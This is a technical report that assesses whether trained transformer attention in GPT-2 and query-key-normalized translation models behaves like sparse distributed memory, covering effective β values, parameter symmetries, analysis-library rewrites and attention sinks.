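This is the formula Bricken and Pehlevan derived from SDM for unit vectors, with g as β. One can read β from the trained model without running any text through it.

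Henry and colleagues trained translation models for five language pairs: Arabic, Slovak and Galician into English, and English into Hebrew and Vietnamese. The training sets were small, from 10,000 to 214,000 examples. Their article doesn't list the trained values of g, but Bricken and Pehlevan obtained them privately from Henry and colleagues and report that β was between 10 and 25 across all heads and layers of the five models.

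All the models began training with a β already inside this range and close to the reference values for critical distance and signal-to-noise. Henry and colleagues set the starting value of g to log₂(L² − L), where L is a length that 97.5% of the training sentences do not exceed. L was between 72 and 79 tokens, which gives starting values between 12.3 and 12.6 (own arithmetic). Training spread the values out on both sides, so the final range doesn't just reflect the starting values. It would be stronger evidence for SDM if models that started at 1 or 100 had also ended between 10 and 25.

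The reference radii also assume 1,024 patterns, but these models rarely had more than 79 tokens to attend to in a sentence. With 75 patterns, the best radius for signal-to-noise rises only from 11 to 12 (own arithmetic). The best radius for critical distance changes more, to between 16 and 22 for 512 patterns or fewer. This lowers its reference β to between 6.6 and 11.5, taking the slope over the first two bits (own arithmetic), and most of the learned range is above that. The learned values still lie between the references for critical distance and capacity. But Bricken and Pehlevan's remark that they agree particularly well with the references for critical distance and signal-to-noise depends partly on assuming 1,024 patterns, more than the models ever had.

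Bricken and Pehlevan also argue that SDM predicted query-key normalization, since SDM requires unit vectors and a suitable β. Henry and colleagues had already published the method, so SDM explains it after the fact. The method also improved translation only modestly, by an average of 0.928 BLEU (a 0-to-100 score for overlap with human translations), and Galician alone contributed nearly half of the total gain (own arithmetic). Henry and colleagues also normalized vectors outside attention differently from the earlier system, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalizing queries and keys.

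In a blog post about the paper, Bricken gives "a weak yes" to the question of whether trained attention approximates SDM. The models with learned β were translation models, although the post describes them as a variant of GPT-2, so the cleaner of the two measurements wasn't made on GPT-2.

### Which radii the measurements fit

The table converts the ends of both ranges into radii for 64-bit addresses, using the two more accurate methods for matching a radius to a β. The radii are approximate and were calculated for this report.

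| β | What it is | Radius by slope over the first two bits | Radius by least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bottom of GPT-2's main range | 28 | 24 |
| 12 | Top of GPT-2's main range | 15 or 16 | 13 |
| 10 | Lowest learned β | 17 or 18 | 14 or 15 |
| 25 | Highest learned β | 7 | 6 |

The learned β values cover the best radii for critical distance (15) and signal-to-noise (11) but do not reach the best radius for capacity (5). The upper end of GPT-2's main β range reaches only the radius for critical distance, and most of the range corresponds to larger radii.

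Taken at face value, GPT-2's lowest β values are a problem for the theory. Retrieval failed completely in the simulations at a radius of 27, and a head with a β of 3 would do about as badly. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that a smaller effective number of patterns could account for GPT-2's low values. But the largest radius they give for this case, 22, corresponds to a β of about 6.6 by the slope and about 4 by the least-squares fit (own arithmetic), so their explanation covers much of the range but not its lowest values.

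At the other extreme, a β of 71 is too high to match any radius. The smallest circle that contains anything besides its own centre has a radius of 1, and its slope over the first two bits is 55.7 (own arithmetic). A head with a β above that acts more like an exact lookup than a distributed memory, but very few heads come close.

The main ranges of the GPT-2 and learned values overlap only from 10 to 12, although Bricken and Pehlevan describe the two sets as largely in agreement. Henry and colleagues' models have higher βs than GPT-2, which is surprising because they wanted normalization to make attention less concentrated and found that it did in an informal comparison of four heads. The most likely reason is that the two numbers measure different things. A learned β is the largest softmax input a head could produce, with a cosine of 1, while an effective β is the largest input it did produce.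 A fair comparison would require running text through the translation models and recording their largest softmax inputs as well.

### Are the GPT-2 values lower bounds?

Bricken and Pehlevan also note that their texts may never have produced a query and key that point the same way, so they regard the GPT-2 values as lower bounds on the true βs.

Random vectors give an idea of how large the error could be. A text of 700 tokens contains about 245,000 pairs of a query and a visible key. If the queries and keys were random directions in 64 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.52, and a head with a true β of 12 would have an effective β of about 6 (own arithmetic). Doubling GPT-2's main range to correct for this gives 6 to 24, which is much closer to the learned values, so the correction could be large enough to reconcile the two measurements. However, trained queries and keys are not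 random. A head whose queries often closely match a key needs a smaller correction, and a head whose queries point away from its keys needs a larger one.

The 195-token text gave lower values than the other seven, which supports the claim that the measurement misses the true maximum. Bricken and Pehlevan take this as a sign that the method needs many long inputs. Random vectors should show a drop of about a tenth, because 195 tokens provide only about 19,000 pairs, whose largest cosine is about 0.46 (own arithmetic). But the texts also differed in content, and with only one short text, the effect of length can't be separated from that of subject or style.

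A better test would be to cut each of the long texts at 195 tokens, then at 400, and measure how the maximum grows. This is easy in GPT-2 because its causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the first 195 tokens of a text have the same queries and keys whether or not the rest follows. A brief search found no replication or re-analysis of the GPT-2 measurement.

Longer texts alone would not solve the problem. For random vectors, pooling seven 700-token texts raises the largest cosine only from 0.52 to 0.56 (own arithmetic). It would be more useful to measure the lengths of the queries and keys, which the same calculation provides, and calculate the bracketed part of the formula directly. This would also show how much the lengths vary within a head, and so whether it has even roughly a single β.

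The term "lower bound" is accurate only for the query-key pair with the greatest product of lengths. One unusually long key can set the effective β for a whole head, making the value too high for a typical query, as it was for two of the three keys in the example. The maximum also isn't a well-defined measure of sharpness, because adding the same number to all of a query's softmax inputs changes the maximum but not the attention weights.

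This defence also weakens the evidence, because if the GPT-2 values are only lower bounds, they can't show that the true values stay below the reference for capacity. A lower bound of 12 is compatible with a true β of 15, which would fit SDM, but also with one of 60, which would not. Bricken and Pehlevan can use the GPT-2 values to support the learned values only by assuming that the correction is moderate.

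### What the test can refute

The central step in SDM's link with attention is that the circle intersection falls off almost exponentially. GPT-2 can't provide evidence for that step because the softmax formula contains an exponential. Every head's attention weight is exactly exponential in the softmax input, even in an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. The lack of a cut-off is equally uninformative. Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so a trained GPT-2 could not reproduce the cut-off of Kanerva's binary memory even if doing so would help it.

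Training determines the queries and keys, and therefore the range of β and how well the vectors meet SDM's conditions. It would be evidence against the theory if nearly all heads had a β of 0.5, at which attention barely distinguishes one key from another, or of 200, which no SDM radius can match. Large differences in length among a head's keys would count against the assumption of unit vectors.

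GPT-2 could have failed the test of range. OpenAI's code initializes the query and key matrices with random entries that have a standard deviation of 0.02. With these matrices, the softmax inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the effective β for a 700-token text is about 1.5 (own arithmetic). Training therefore raised the effective β of nearly every head to between two and eight times its initial value, towards SDM's reference values.

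But any model that has to pick one token out of many needs softmax inputs of this size. If a head sees 1,024 tokens and all but one have a softmax input of 0, the remaining token needs an input of 6.9 to get half the weight, 9.1 to get 90% and 11.5 to get 99% (own arithmetic). These numbers follow from softmax and the length of the text, without SDM's circles or radii, and they match the upper part of GPT-2's main range at least as well as SDM's references do. Henry and colleagues used similar reasoning when they made the starting value of g grow with sentence length. We would therefore expect heads that range from diffuse to highly selective to have an effective β between 3 and 12, whether or not SDM describes them correctly.

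The reference values range widely, from 9.4 to 28.4 with the least-squares fit, which makes agreement by chance more likely, and the lower-bound argument extends that range downwards for GPT-2. The test can rule out extreme values, but it can't distinguish SDM from other theories that predict moderately selective attention.

Testing the exponential itself requires a model that can learn some other weighting. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) describes translation models that can do this because they replace softmax with a family of functions whose shape depends on a learned parameter α. An α of 1 gives softmax, while larger values give some tokens a weight of exactly zero, much as binary SDM does for patterns beyond a distance of 2d. After training, many heads had fully dense weights and others had sparse ones. Most heads became denser early in training, before converging. So not every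 head converges to softmax when α is learned. The experiment doesn't decide for or against SDM, because this family of functions does not include the circle intersection. A direct test would train one model with weights from the circle intersection and another with softmax, and let both learn their own sharpness.

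## Which attention quantities a trained checkpoint determines

Two models can have different parameters and still produce the same attention weights for every text. A checkpoint contains one of these equivalent sets of parameters. The effective β, the cosines between queries and keys, and the lengths of both can differ between sets, so their values depend partly on which set the checkpoint contains.

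### Adding one vector to every key

Suppose a query has softmax inputs of 6, 4 and 1, which give weights of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Adding the same vector c to all three keys changes every dot product by the same amount, since q·(k + c) = q·k + q·c. If that amount is 40, dividing by 8 raises each softmax input by 5, to 11, 9 and 6. This multiplies every exponential and their sum by e⁵, so the weights stay the same, but the effective β rises from 6 to 11. That moves it from below SDM's least-squares reference value for critical distance (9.4) to between that value and the one for signal-to-noise (14.4).

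GPT-2 contains a vector of this kind, the key bias, which is the learned offset that a head adds to every key. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, prove that this bias has no effect on attention. Writing out the dot product shows why. Let x be the vector of the token that attends and y the vector of a token it can attend to:

(W_Q x + b_Q)·(W_K y + b_K) = W_Q x·W_K y + b_Q·W_K y + W_Q x·b_K + b_Q·b_K

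The last two terms contain the key bias b_K but not y, so they are the same for every visible token and softmax cancels them. The query bias b_Q still matters. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out that its term b_Q·W_K y depends only on the token that receives attention, so it can raise a token's attention score for every query.

Namazifar and colleagues checked the proof on the language models RoBERTa and BART. They replaced all the key biases with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, and ran 100 sentences through each model. No entry in the final layer's vectors changed by more than 0.0001, which they attribute to rounding. Similar changes to the query biases changed some entries by far more, up to about 100 in one model. In a version of RoBERTa trained to classify sentiment, random key biases left the accuracy at 96.4%, while random query biases reduced it to 70.1%.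 They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch with and without the key bias. Over three runs each, the average test loss was 2.9251 with the key bias and 2.9250 without it.

The key bias in OpenAI's released GPT-2 was not measured, so its contribution to the effective βs is unknown, though it may be small. OpenAI's code initializes the bias to zero, and because the bias has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero apart from rounding errors. But optimizers such as Adam scale up tiny gradients, so rounding errors could still have moved it.

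Even if the key bias were zero, all keys would still share a common vector. LayerNorm adds a learned shift to every token's vector, and the key matrix maps that shift to this common vector. Training does change it, because the same shift also feeds into the queries and values. More generally, subtracting a text's average key from every key in it doesn't change any attention weight.

Subtracting each query's average softmax input over the tokens it can see fixes this. In the example, the largest input exceeds the average by 2.33 before and after the change. This difference also suits SDM better than the raw maximum, because random patterns have an average cosine of zero with the query, so a perfect match exceeds the average pattern by exactly β.

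Bricken and Pehlevan's softmax inputs, pooled across heads, centre close to zero, which suggests that this correction is small for a typical head. But positive offsets in some heads could cancel negative ones in others, and an unusual head, like the one with an effective β of 71, could have a large offset. Offsets also weaken their argument from the many negative inputs, because adding the same vector to every key can change the sign of inputs without changing the attention weights.

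### Changing the coordinates of queries and keys

The next change leaves even the softmax inputs alone. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix A, and every key by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ. The dot products stay the same:

(Aq)·(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = q·k

Cosines change when A stretches some directions more than others, but not when it scales them all equally, as when it doubles every query and so halves every key. Suppose q = (1, 0) and k = (1, 1), whose dot product is 1 and whose cosine is 0.71. If A multiplies the second entry of every query by 10, the second entry of every key shrinks to a tenth. The query is still (1, 0) and the key becomes (1, 0.1), so the dot product is still 1 but the cosine rises to 0.995. With the conversion for 64-bit addresses, the Hamming distance falls from 9 to 0. If A instead divides the second entry of every query by 10, the key becomes (1,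 10), with a cosine of 0.10 and a Hamming distance of 28.

Multiplying a checkpoint's query matrix and query bias by an invertible matrix A, and its key matrix and key bias by A⁻ᵀ, gives a new checkpoint with identical outputs (*Architecture Before the Formula*, 2026).

Such a change can also change which token is the best match. In the three-token example at the start of the report, the token with the most weight did not have the highest cosine. Doubling the second entry of the query (8, 4) and halving the second entry of each key gives the query (8, 8) and the following values (own arithmetic).

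| Token | Original key | Original cosine | New key | New cosine | Softmax input, both versions | Attention weight, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.89 | (2, 0) | 0.71 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | (1, 4) | 0.65 | (1, 2) | 0.95 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.45 | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.09 |

In the new version, the second token is the nearest address and also gets the most weight, as SDM requires, even though the two versions are the same head.

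Elhage, Nanda and colleagues avoid the problem in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) by leaving out queries and keys. Ignoring biases and LayerNorm, they write the dot product as xᵀW_QK y, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K doesn't change W_QK. They note that the individual entries of queries and keys have no special meaning, and later work in the same series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, also analyses attention scores through W_QK. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) also uses this product, together with the product of the value and output matrices, as the standard form of a head when comparing models.

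According to a theorem in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), a multi-head attention layer without biases has only three freedoms of this kind: the choice of A in each head, a similar choice for the head's values and output matrix, and the order of the heads. A head's number within its layer is therefore arbitrary. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that these freedoms make 1/(2H) of the attention parameters redundant in a layer with H heads. This is about 4% for GPT-2 small, which is still enough to change almost every cosine.

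### What a theory stated in cosines can still claim

SDM requires the cosine between a query and a key, but GPT-2's attention fixes only the product of that cosine and the two vectors' lengths. The previous section suggested measuring these lengths. The measurements correctly describe the stored checkpoint, but an equivalent checkpoint can have different lengths.

Training influences which coordinates are stored, but these coordinates depend on the training method and the starting values, and they add nothing to a theory of what the trained head computes. Weight decay, a common training method that continually shrinks all parameters, favours the smallest of the equivalent pairs of query and key matrices. Morrow notes that gradients do not point along the redundant directions, but that optimizers with momentum can still move parameters along them.

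A better version of the SDM claim would be that *some* choice of A and of a common key vector gives all of a head's queries and keys roughly equal lengths. A researcher could test this by searching for the best choice in each head. Apart from rotations, which do not affect lengths, A has 2,080 adjustable numbers and the common vector has 64, while a 700-token text supplies only 1,400 lengths to fit (own arithmetic). Roughly equal lengths would therefore be real evidence that the head compares directions only if they also held on new texts.

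In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 190-million-parameter language model with standard attention, then exchanged the lengths of keys between texts while keeping their directions. The prediction loss rose by 0.188, so the model uses information in the key lengths. This counts against treating the stored keys as unit vectors. However, the size of the increase depends on the choice of coordinates, and the result doesn't rule out coordinates in which the lengths are nearly equal.

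### How analysis libraries rewrite the parameters

Libraries for inspecting models deliberately use some of these freedoms. TransformerLens, which Li and colleagues used on GPT-2, can replace a checkpoint with an equivalent one that is easier to analyse. Older versions apply several such rewrites by default, according to the library's *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page.

Folding LayerNorm multiplies its learned scale into the matrices that follow and moves its learned shift into their biases. Only the subtraction of the mean and the division by the standard deviation remain as a separate step. The queries, keys and softmax inputs stay the same, apart from rounding, but the vectors recorded just after LayerNorm, the entries of the query and key matrices and of W_QK, and the key bias all change. The folded key bias is OpenAI's key bias plus the contribution of LayerNorm's shift. That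 makes it the wrong number for deciding whether training moved the key bias away from zero, but more useful for estimating how much of the effective β comes from a common vector.

Centring subtracts the mean, which LayerNorm would discard anyway, from everything a layer writes into a token's vector. This may change the lengths of those vectors before LayerNorm, but it again leaves the queries and keys unchanged. The notes in *further comments* derive both rewrites step by step, and add that it isn't clear why removing the mean is useful.

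Another default moves each head's value bias into the layer's output bias. This changes the value vectors and their lengths. The layer's output stays the same because the attention weights sum to 1, so the value bias always adds the same vector to it.

TransformerLens has an optional rewrite, off by default, that changes the queries and keys themselves. It is described as experimental on the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page. The rewrite applies a singular value decomposition, which splits W_QK into perpendicular directions with a strength for each, and divides every strength equally between the query and key matrices. This preserves dot products but generally changes cosines and lengths. Because the decomposition includes the biases, the resulting cosines can depend on the key bias, which has no effect on attention. Setting the key bias to zero before the rewrite removes this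 dependence.

TransformerLens changed its defaults on 17 April 2026. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the library's new loader keeps the original parameters unless the user asks for the old processing. The same analysis can therefore give different matrix entries, key biases and value lengths depending on the version. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page describes how to restore the old behaviour, or to keep the old names for recorded quantities without rewriting any parameters. The change does not affect Li and colleagues' softmax inputs.

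A separate default in the older loader does alter attention. When the input is a string, the loader adds a beginning-of-text token that every head can attend to. Studies being compared therefore need the same setting for this token, even if they examine only attention weights.

### What survives

The table shows how the two changes affect the quantities used to test memory models. Its entries are for an A that is not just a rotation or a uniform rescaling, since those leave every cosine unchanged.

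| Quantity | One vector added to every key | Queries multiplied by A, keys by A⁻ᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | Same | Same |
| Difference between two softmax inputs of one query | Same | Same |
| Standard deviation of one query's softmax inputs | Same | Same |
| Largest softmax input (effective β) | Changes | Same |
| Share of softmax inputs below zero | Can change | Same |
| Length of a query | Same | Changes |
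| Length of a key | Changes | Changes |
| Cosine between a query and a key | Changes | Changes |

The difference between two softmax inputs is the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so the first three rows hold the same information in different forms. For example, inputs of 6 and 4 always give weights in the ratio e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1.

SDM also predicts the standard deviation of the softmax inputs. The cosines between a query and random patterns in 64 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/8, so the softmax inputs have a standard deviation of β/8. The least-squares values of β give 1.2 for the critical-distance radius, 1.8 for signal-to-noise and 3.6 for capacity (own arithmetic). Measuring the standard deviation for each query in GPT-2 would be easy and would avoid both problems described above, but it wouldn't isolate β. A standard deviation of 1.8 could come from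 a β of 14.4 and random keys, or from a β twice as large and keys whose cosines vary half as much.

These quantities can also depend on how training went. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* compares single-layer models that learn separate query and key matrices with models that learn the combined matrix directly, and reports that some of these arrangements produce sharper attention to the relevant tokens at a similar training loss. The sharpness of a trained model's attention is therefore a property of that model that its task did not necessarily require.

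### Newer models and query-key normalization

GPT-2 allows every invertible A because it adds position vectors to the tokens before the first layer. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of entries and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A must then commute with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair. Morrow counts n free numbers per head instead of n², or 64 instead of 4,096 for a head of GPT-2's size. Rotating queries and keys together leaves cosines unchanged, but rescaling the pairs unequally still changes them.

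If a model adds the key bias before applying RoPE, the rotation also turns the bias by a different angle at each position, so the bias's dot product with a query varies across tokens. The proof that the key bias is redundant therefore applies to GPT-2 but not to such a model.

In grouped-query attention, which some newer models use, several query heads share one set of keys, so all the query heads in a group must use the same A. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows this for simple rescaling. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves it for invertible matrices in general, assuming that the parameter matrices have full rank.

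Query-key normalization removes much more of the ambiguity. In Henry and colleagues' version, each softmax input is a learned β times the cosine between query and key. Stretching the queries in one direction now changes their directions, and after normalization, a change in length can no longer compensate. Adding a common vector to the keys before normalization also changes the cosines. In general, only a shared rotation of the queries and keys and overall changes of length leave attention the same, and neither affects the cosines. The model's behaviour therefore determines both the cosines and β, so Henry and colleagues' learned βs suit a test of SDM better than GPT-2's effective βs.

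Tao and colleagues describe normalization as common in current language models and name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. The usual form differs from Henry and colleagues'. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies every entry, or channel, by a learned gain. Let q̂ and k̂ be the query and key before the gains, each of length √n, and let a and b be their gains:

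softmax input = (1/√n) Σ aᵢbᵢq̂ᵢk̂ᵢ, summed over the n channels

If the product aᵢbᵢ is the same in every channel, this is a cosine multiplied by a single β. For n = 64, β is 8 times the product. With all gains at 1, β is 8, which is already fairly close to SDM's reference value of 9.4 for critical distance (own arithmetic). A trained value in that region would therefore be weak evidence for SDM.

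Unequal gains bring back two difficulties. First, a head no longer has a single β. If the products range from 0.5 to 2, a query that exactly matches a key can have a softmax input anywhere from 4 to 16, depending on which channels are large (own arithmetic). Second, multiplying a channel's query gain by 10 and dividing its key gain by 10 leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the cosine between the final vectors, as in the example with (1, 1) and (1, 0.1). With RoPE, the weights stay unchanged only if both channels of a pair get the same factor. A researcher can avoid this second difficulty by computing cosines before the gains are applied and reporting the products aᵢbᵢ instead of the separate gains. The lengths within a head are fixed only if the model normalizes each head separately, rather than all the heads of a layer together.

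When Tao and colleagues repeated their exchange of key lengths on a normalized model, the loss rose by only 0.00012, compared with 0.188 for standard attention. The validation loss was 4.10 with normalization and 4.19 without it at 190 million parameters, and 2.90 and 2.89 at 7 billion. Models that come close to SDM's condition of equal lengths can therefore predict text about as well as models that do not, although this doesn't show that a standard model like GPT-2 attends in the same way. Tao and colleagues also describe QUEST, a variant that normalizes only the keys, so each query keeps its own length and, in effect, its own β.

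The learned gains in OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 could be compared directly with SDM, but the available analyses report few values. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) gives a gain of 2.0 for its own models, but this is the value before training. It corresponds to a β of 32 in a head with 64 channels and the usual division by √n (own arithmetic). The parameters of OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 are public, so a researcher can read the trained gains from the checkpoints without running the models on any text.

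## First-token attention and value-vector length

Equivalent checkpoints all give the same attention weights, so the weights are safer to compare with a memory model than cosines or vector lengths. But a large weight doesn't show that a head retrieved a memory. The token may get a large weight regardless of the query, as the first token of a text often does in GPT-2, or its value vector may be so short that it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

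### How much weight the first token gets

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found that a model's performance on very long texts dropped if it kept only the most recent tokens in view, but held up if it also kept the first few. They then trained two models with 160 million parameters each, one with a special token added at the start of every training text. That model concentrated its attention on the added token across its layers and heads and needed no other sink for long texts, while the ordinary model needed several.

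*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) had already reported this effect in GPT-2 small, where 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. Vig and Belinkov called it null attention because tokens seemed to attend to the first token by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant.

The larger versions behave similarly. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 medium, the second smallest version, the first token gets 52% of all attention and is the most attended token for 76% of query-head pairs. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, 77% of heads give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3 on ordinary text.

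Gu and colleagues also tested meaningless texts. With random tokens, 70% of GPT-2 XL's heads still had a sink, so using a list of random tokens, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem. With a single token repeated throughout, 62% of GPT-2 XL's heads had a sink, but none did in Mistral-7B and two LLaMA models. Those three models don't add position vectors to their tokens, so the repeated tokens all start with the same vector. GPT-2 does add position vectors, so its first token still differs from the rest.

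### How GPT-2 produces the sink

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink through GPT-2 small using 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens.

The feed-forward network in the first layer transforms the first token's position vector into a signal with extreme values in three of the 768 entries, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The token's vector carries this signal into later layers, where the key matrices turn it into keys that point in much the same direction as the heads' query biases.

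The dot product of the query bias and such a key is the term b_Q·W_K y from the previous section, so the signal raises the first token's softmax input for every query in the head.

Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of this process at a time to check that each part matters. They measured the attention weight on the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11 and over queries from the second half of each text.

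| Change to GPT-2 small | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 0.017 |
| Exchange the transformed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Exchange their original position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero, keeping its position | 0.561 |
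| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key-matrix entries for the three extreme values | 0.367 |
| Zero the key-matrix entries for three random values | 0.563 |

If attention were perfectly even, the first token would receive an average weight of 0.034 in these texts (own arithmetic). Exchanging the transformed signals thus removes the first token's advantage completely, while deleting the word changes almost nothing. The sink depends on the first token's position and has little to do with its content.

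With the query biases set to zero, the first token still receives seven times the even share of attention, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model must contribute. LayerNorm's learned shift may be one of them, since it also adds a common vector to all of a head's queries and remains when the query bias is zero. They also point out that other models have sinks without query biases, feed-forward networks or position vectors, so this explanation applies to GPT-2 and not to transformers in general.

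The sink complicates the effective β test. Suppose the first token of a 700-token text gets 56% of a query's weight and the other 699 tokens have equal softmax inputs. The first token's input must then be 6.8 higher than theirs (own arithmetic), near the middle of GPT-2's main range of 3 to 12. Bricken and Pehlevan took the largest softmax input in each head and mention no exception for the first token. Many of their values could therefore reflect the strength of a sink instead of how sharply a head selects a matching key.

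The peak in the middle layers could have the same cause, since sinks are known to be weaker in the first three layers and the last. Ran-Milo and colleagues left those layers out for this reason. This explanation would be easy to test by repeating the measurement without the first token. If the peak disappeared, it would no longer be evidence that the middle layers retrieve from very few patterns.

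### What the sink may be for

Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 forms a sink but make no claim about why. Vig and Belinkov's remark about attention by default suggests that the sink may be a resting state for heads with nothing to retrieve. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so such a head must still attend to something. If it puts its weight on a token with a very short value vector, its output is close to zero.

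*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token. Of the value vectors plotted in the paper, the start token's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models with about 60 million parameters. In one version, they gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token. Prediction loss was almost unchanged, at 3.72 compared with 3.73 for the standard model. They then gave the extra key a fixed value vector of length 20. Depending on the vector's direction, the share of heads with a sink on the extra key fell to 1.5% or zero, and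 sinks returned to the first token. Evidently, sinks in these models tend to form where they add little to the output.

Replacing softmax with a function whose weights need not sum to 1 had a similar effect. Fewer than 1% of heads had a sink, and the loss was 3.70. In models with a billion parameters, this change reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. These results support the resting-state account well, because sinks nearly vanish when a head's attention weights no longer have to sum to 1.

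In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) argues that softmax attention can perform some tasks only if a sink forms. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' results, since their models without sinks did not use standard softmax.

Barbero and colleagues think the sink mainly limits mixing between tokens. Each layer of attention blends information from several tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. Putting weight on the first token leaves less for this blending. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token.

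When Barbero and colleagues trained their own models with a start token always in first position, removing it later raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma 7B depends on its start token in the same way, the wider spread in that experiment could be a result of the model no longer working properly.

Their other evidence avoids this difficulty. Among models of about 120 million parameters, those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the start token rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Both results fit their account, in which longer texts and deeper models should need a stronger brake. But a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid, so the effect of length fits the resting-state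 account too.

The two accounts are compatible, since a resting head also mixes nothing. The resting-state account matters more for testing a memory model, because it implies that a head is retrieving when its weight on the first token falls. Li and colleagues' repeated list can be used to check this in GPT-2. A head that attends to earlier occurrences of a token has none to attend to during the first pass through the list but does during the second, so its weight on the first token should be high in the first pass and fall in the second.

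Some researchers doubt that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. In GPT-2, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector depends only on the token and its position and can't summarize the text that follows. If every text begins with the same start token, the sink contributes a fixed vector in each head, scaled by its attention weight.

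### A sink in a memory model

A sink fits naturally into a memory model as one more stored pattern, with an address close to every query and almost no content. Gu and colleagues' extra key with a value of zero is such a pattern.

Its effect on the output is simple to write down. Let s be the weight on the first token and v₁ its value vector:

output = s × v₁ + (1 − s) × (output of the head without the first token)

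In the earlier three-token example, the softmax inputs were 2, 3 and 1, and the output was (0.33, 0.76). Suppose a sink with a softmax input of 6 and a value of zero comes before the three tokens. The sink gets 93% of the weight, and the other three tokens get 1.7%, 4.6% and 0.6%. The output becomes (0.023, 0.053), which has the same direction but only 7% of the length (own arithmetic). The second token still gets the most weight of the original three, but the head adds very little to the current token's vector.

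Sparse distributed memory (SDM) does not easily explain either property of this pattern. Random 64-bit queries lie about 32 bits from any fixed address. Two circles of radius 15 share no locations if their centers are more than 30 bits apart, so about 65% of random queries would give the sink no weight (own arithmetic). A sink is possible only if a head's queries cluster around one address, as the query bias makes them do in GPT-2. But such clustering violates the assumption of randomness behind SDM's three reference radii.

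The majority vote in Kanerva's memory (SDM) depends only on the sign of each counter total, so an empty pattern, which adds nothing to any counter, leaves the output unchanged whatever its weight. SDM therefore has no counterpart to a head that reduces its output when no other token matches its query. One could add this behavior by replacing the majority vote with attention's weighted average, in which the empty pattern's weight counts toward the total. The result would be a reasonable model of a GPT-2 head, but its sink would come from an added assumption, not from SDM.

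A test based on cosines could even count the sink as a success. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is much shorter than the others but has a high cosine with other tokens' queries. By SDM's standard, the first token would then be the best match for nearly every token in the text.

### Handling the sink in a test

The most common remedy is to drop the first token and divide the remaining weights by their sum. Vig and Belinkov did this when they measured how widely GPT-2's heads spread their attention, a measure that a sink distorts badly. The new weights equal those the head would produce if its softmax excluded the first token. In the example above, they are again 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.

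Renormalizing shows which of the remaining tokens a head prefers, but it hides how much the head retrieves. A head with 7% of its weight left looks the same as one with 100%. Vig and Belinkov dealt with this by also excluding any query that gives the first token more than 90% of its weight, which would remove the query in the example. That is sensible, but the result then describes only queries for which the head was at least partly active, and the 90% limit is arbitrary.

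Another option is to add a start token, which older versions of TransformerLens do by default. Since GPT-2's sink depends on position, the start token should become the sink, so the first real word can be retrieved like any other. Results on start tokens don't carry over from one model to another. In a model that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed start token, adding one didn't meaningfully change the share of heads with a sink (65%) or the loss. In the model they always trained with one, leaving it out destroyed the sink and most of the model's ability to predict text.

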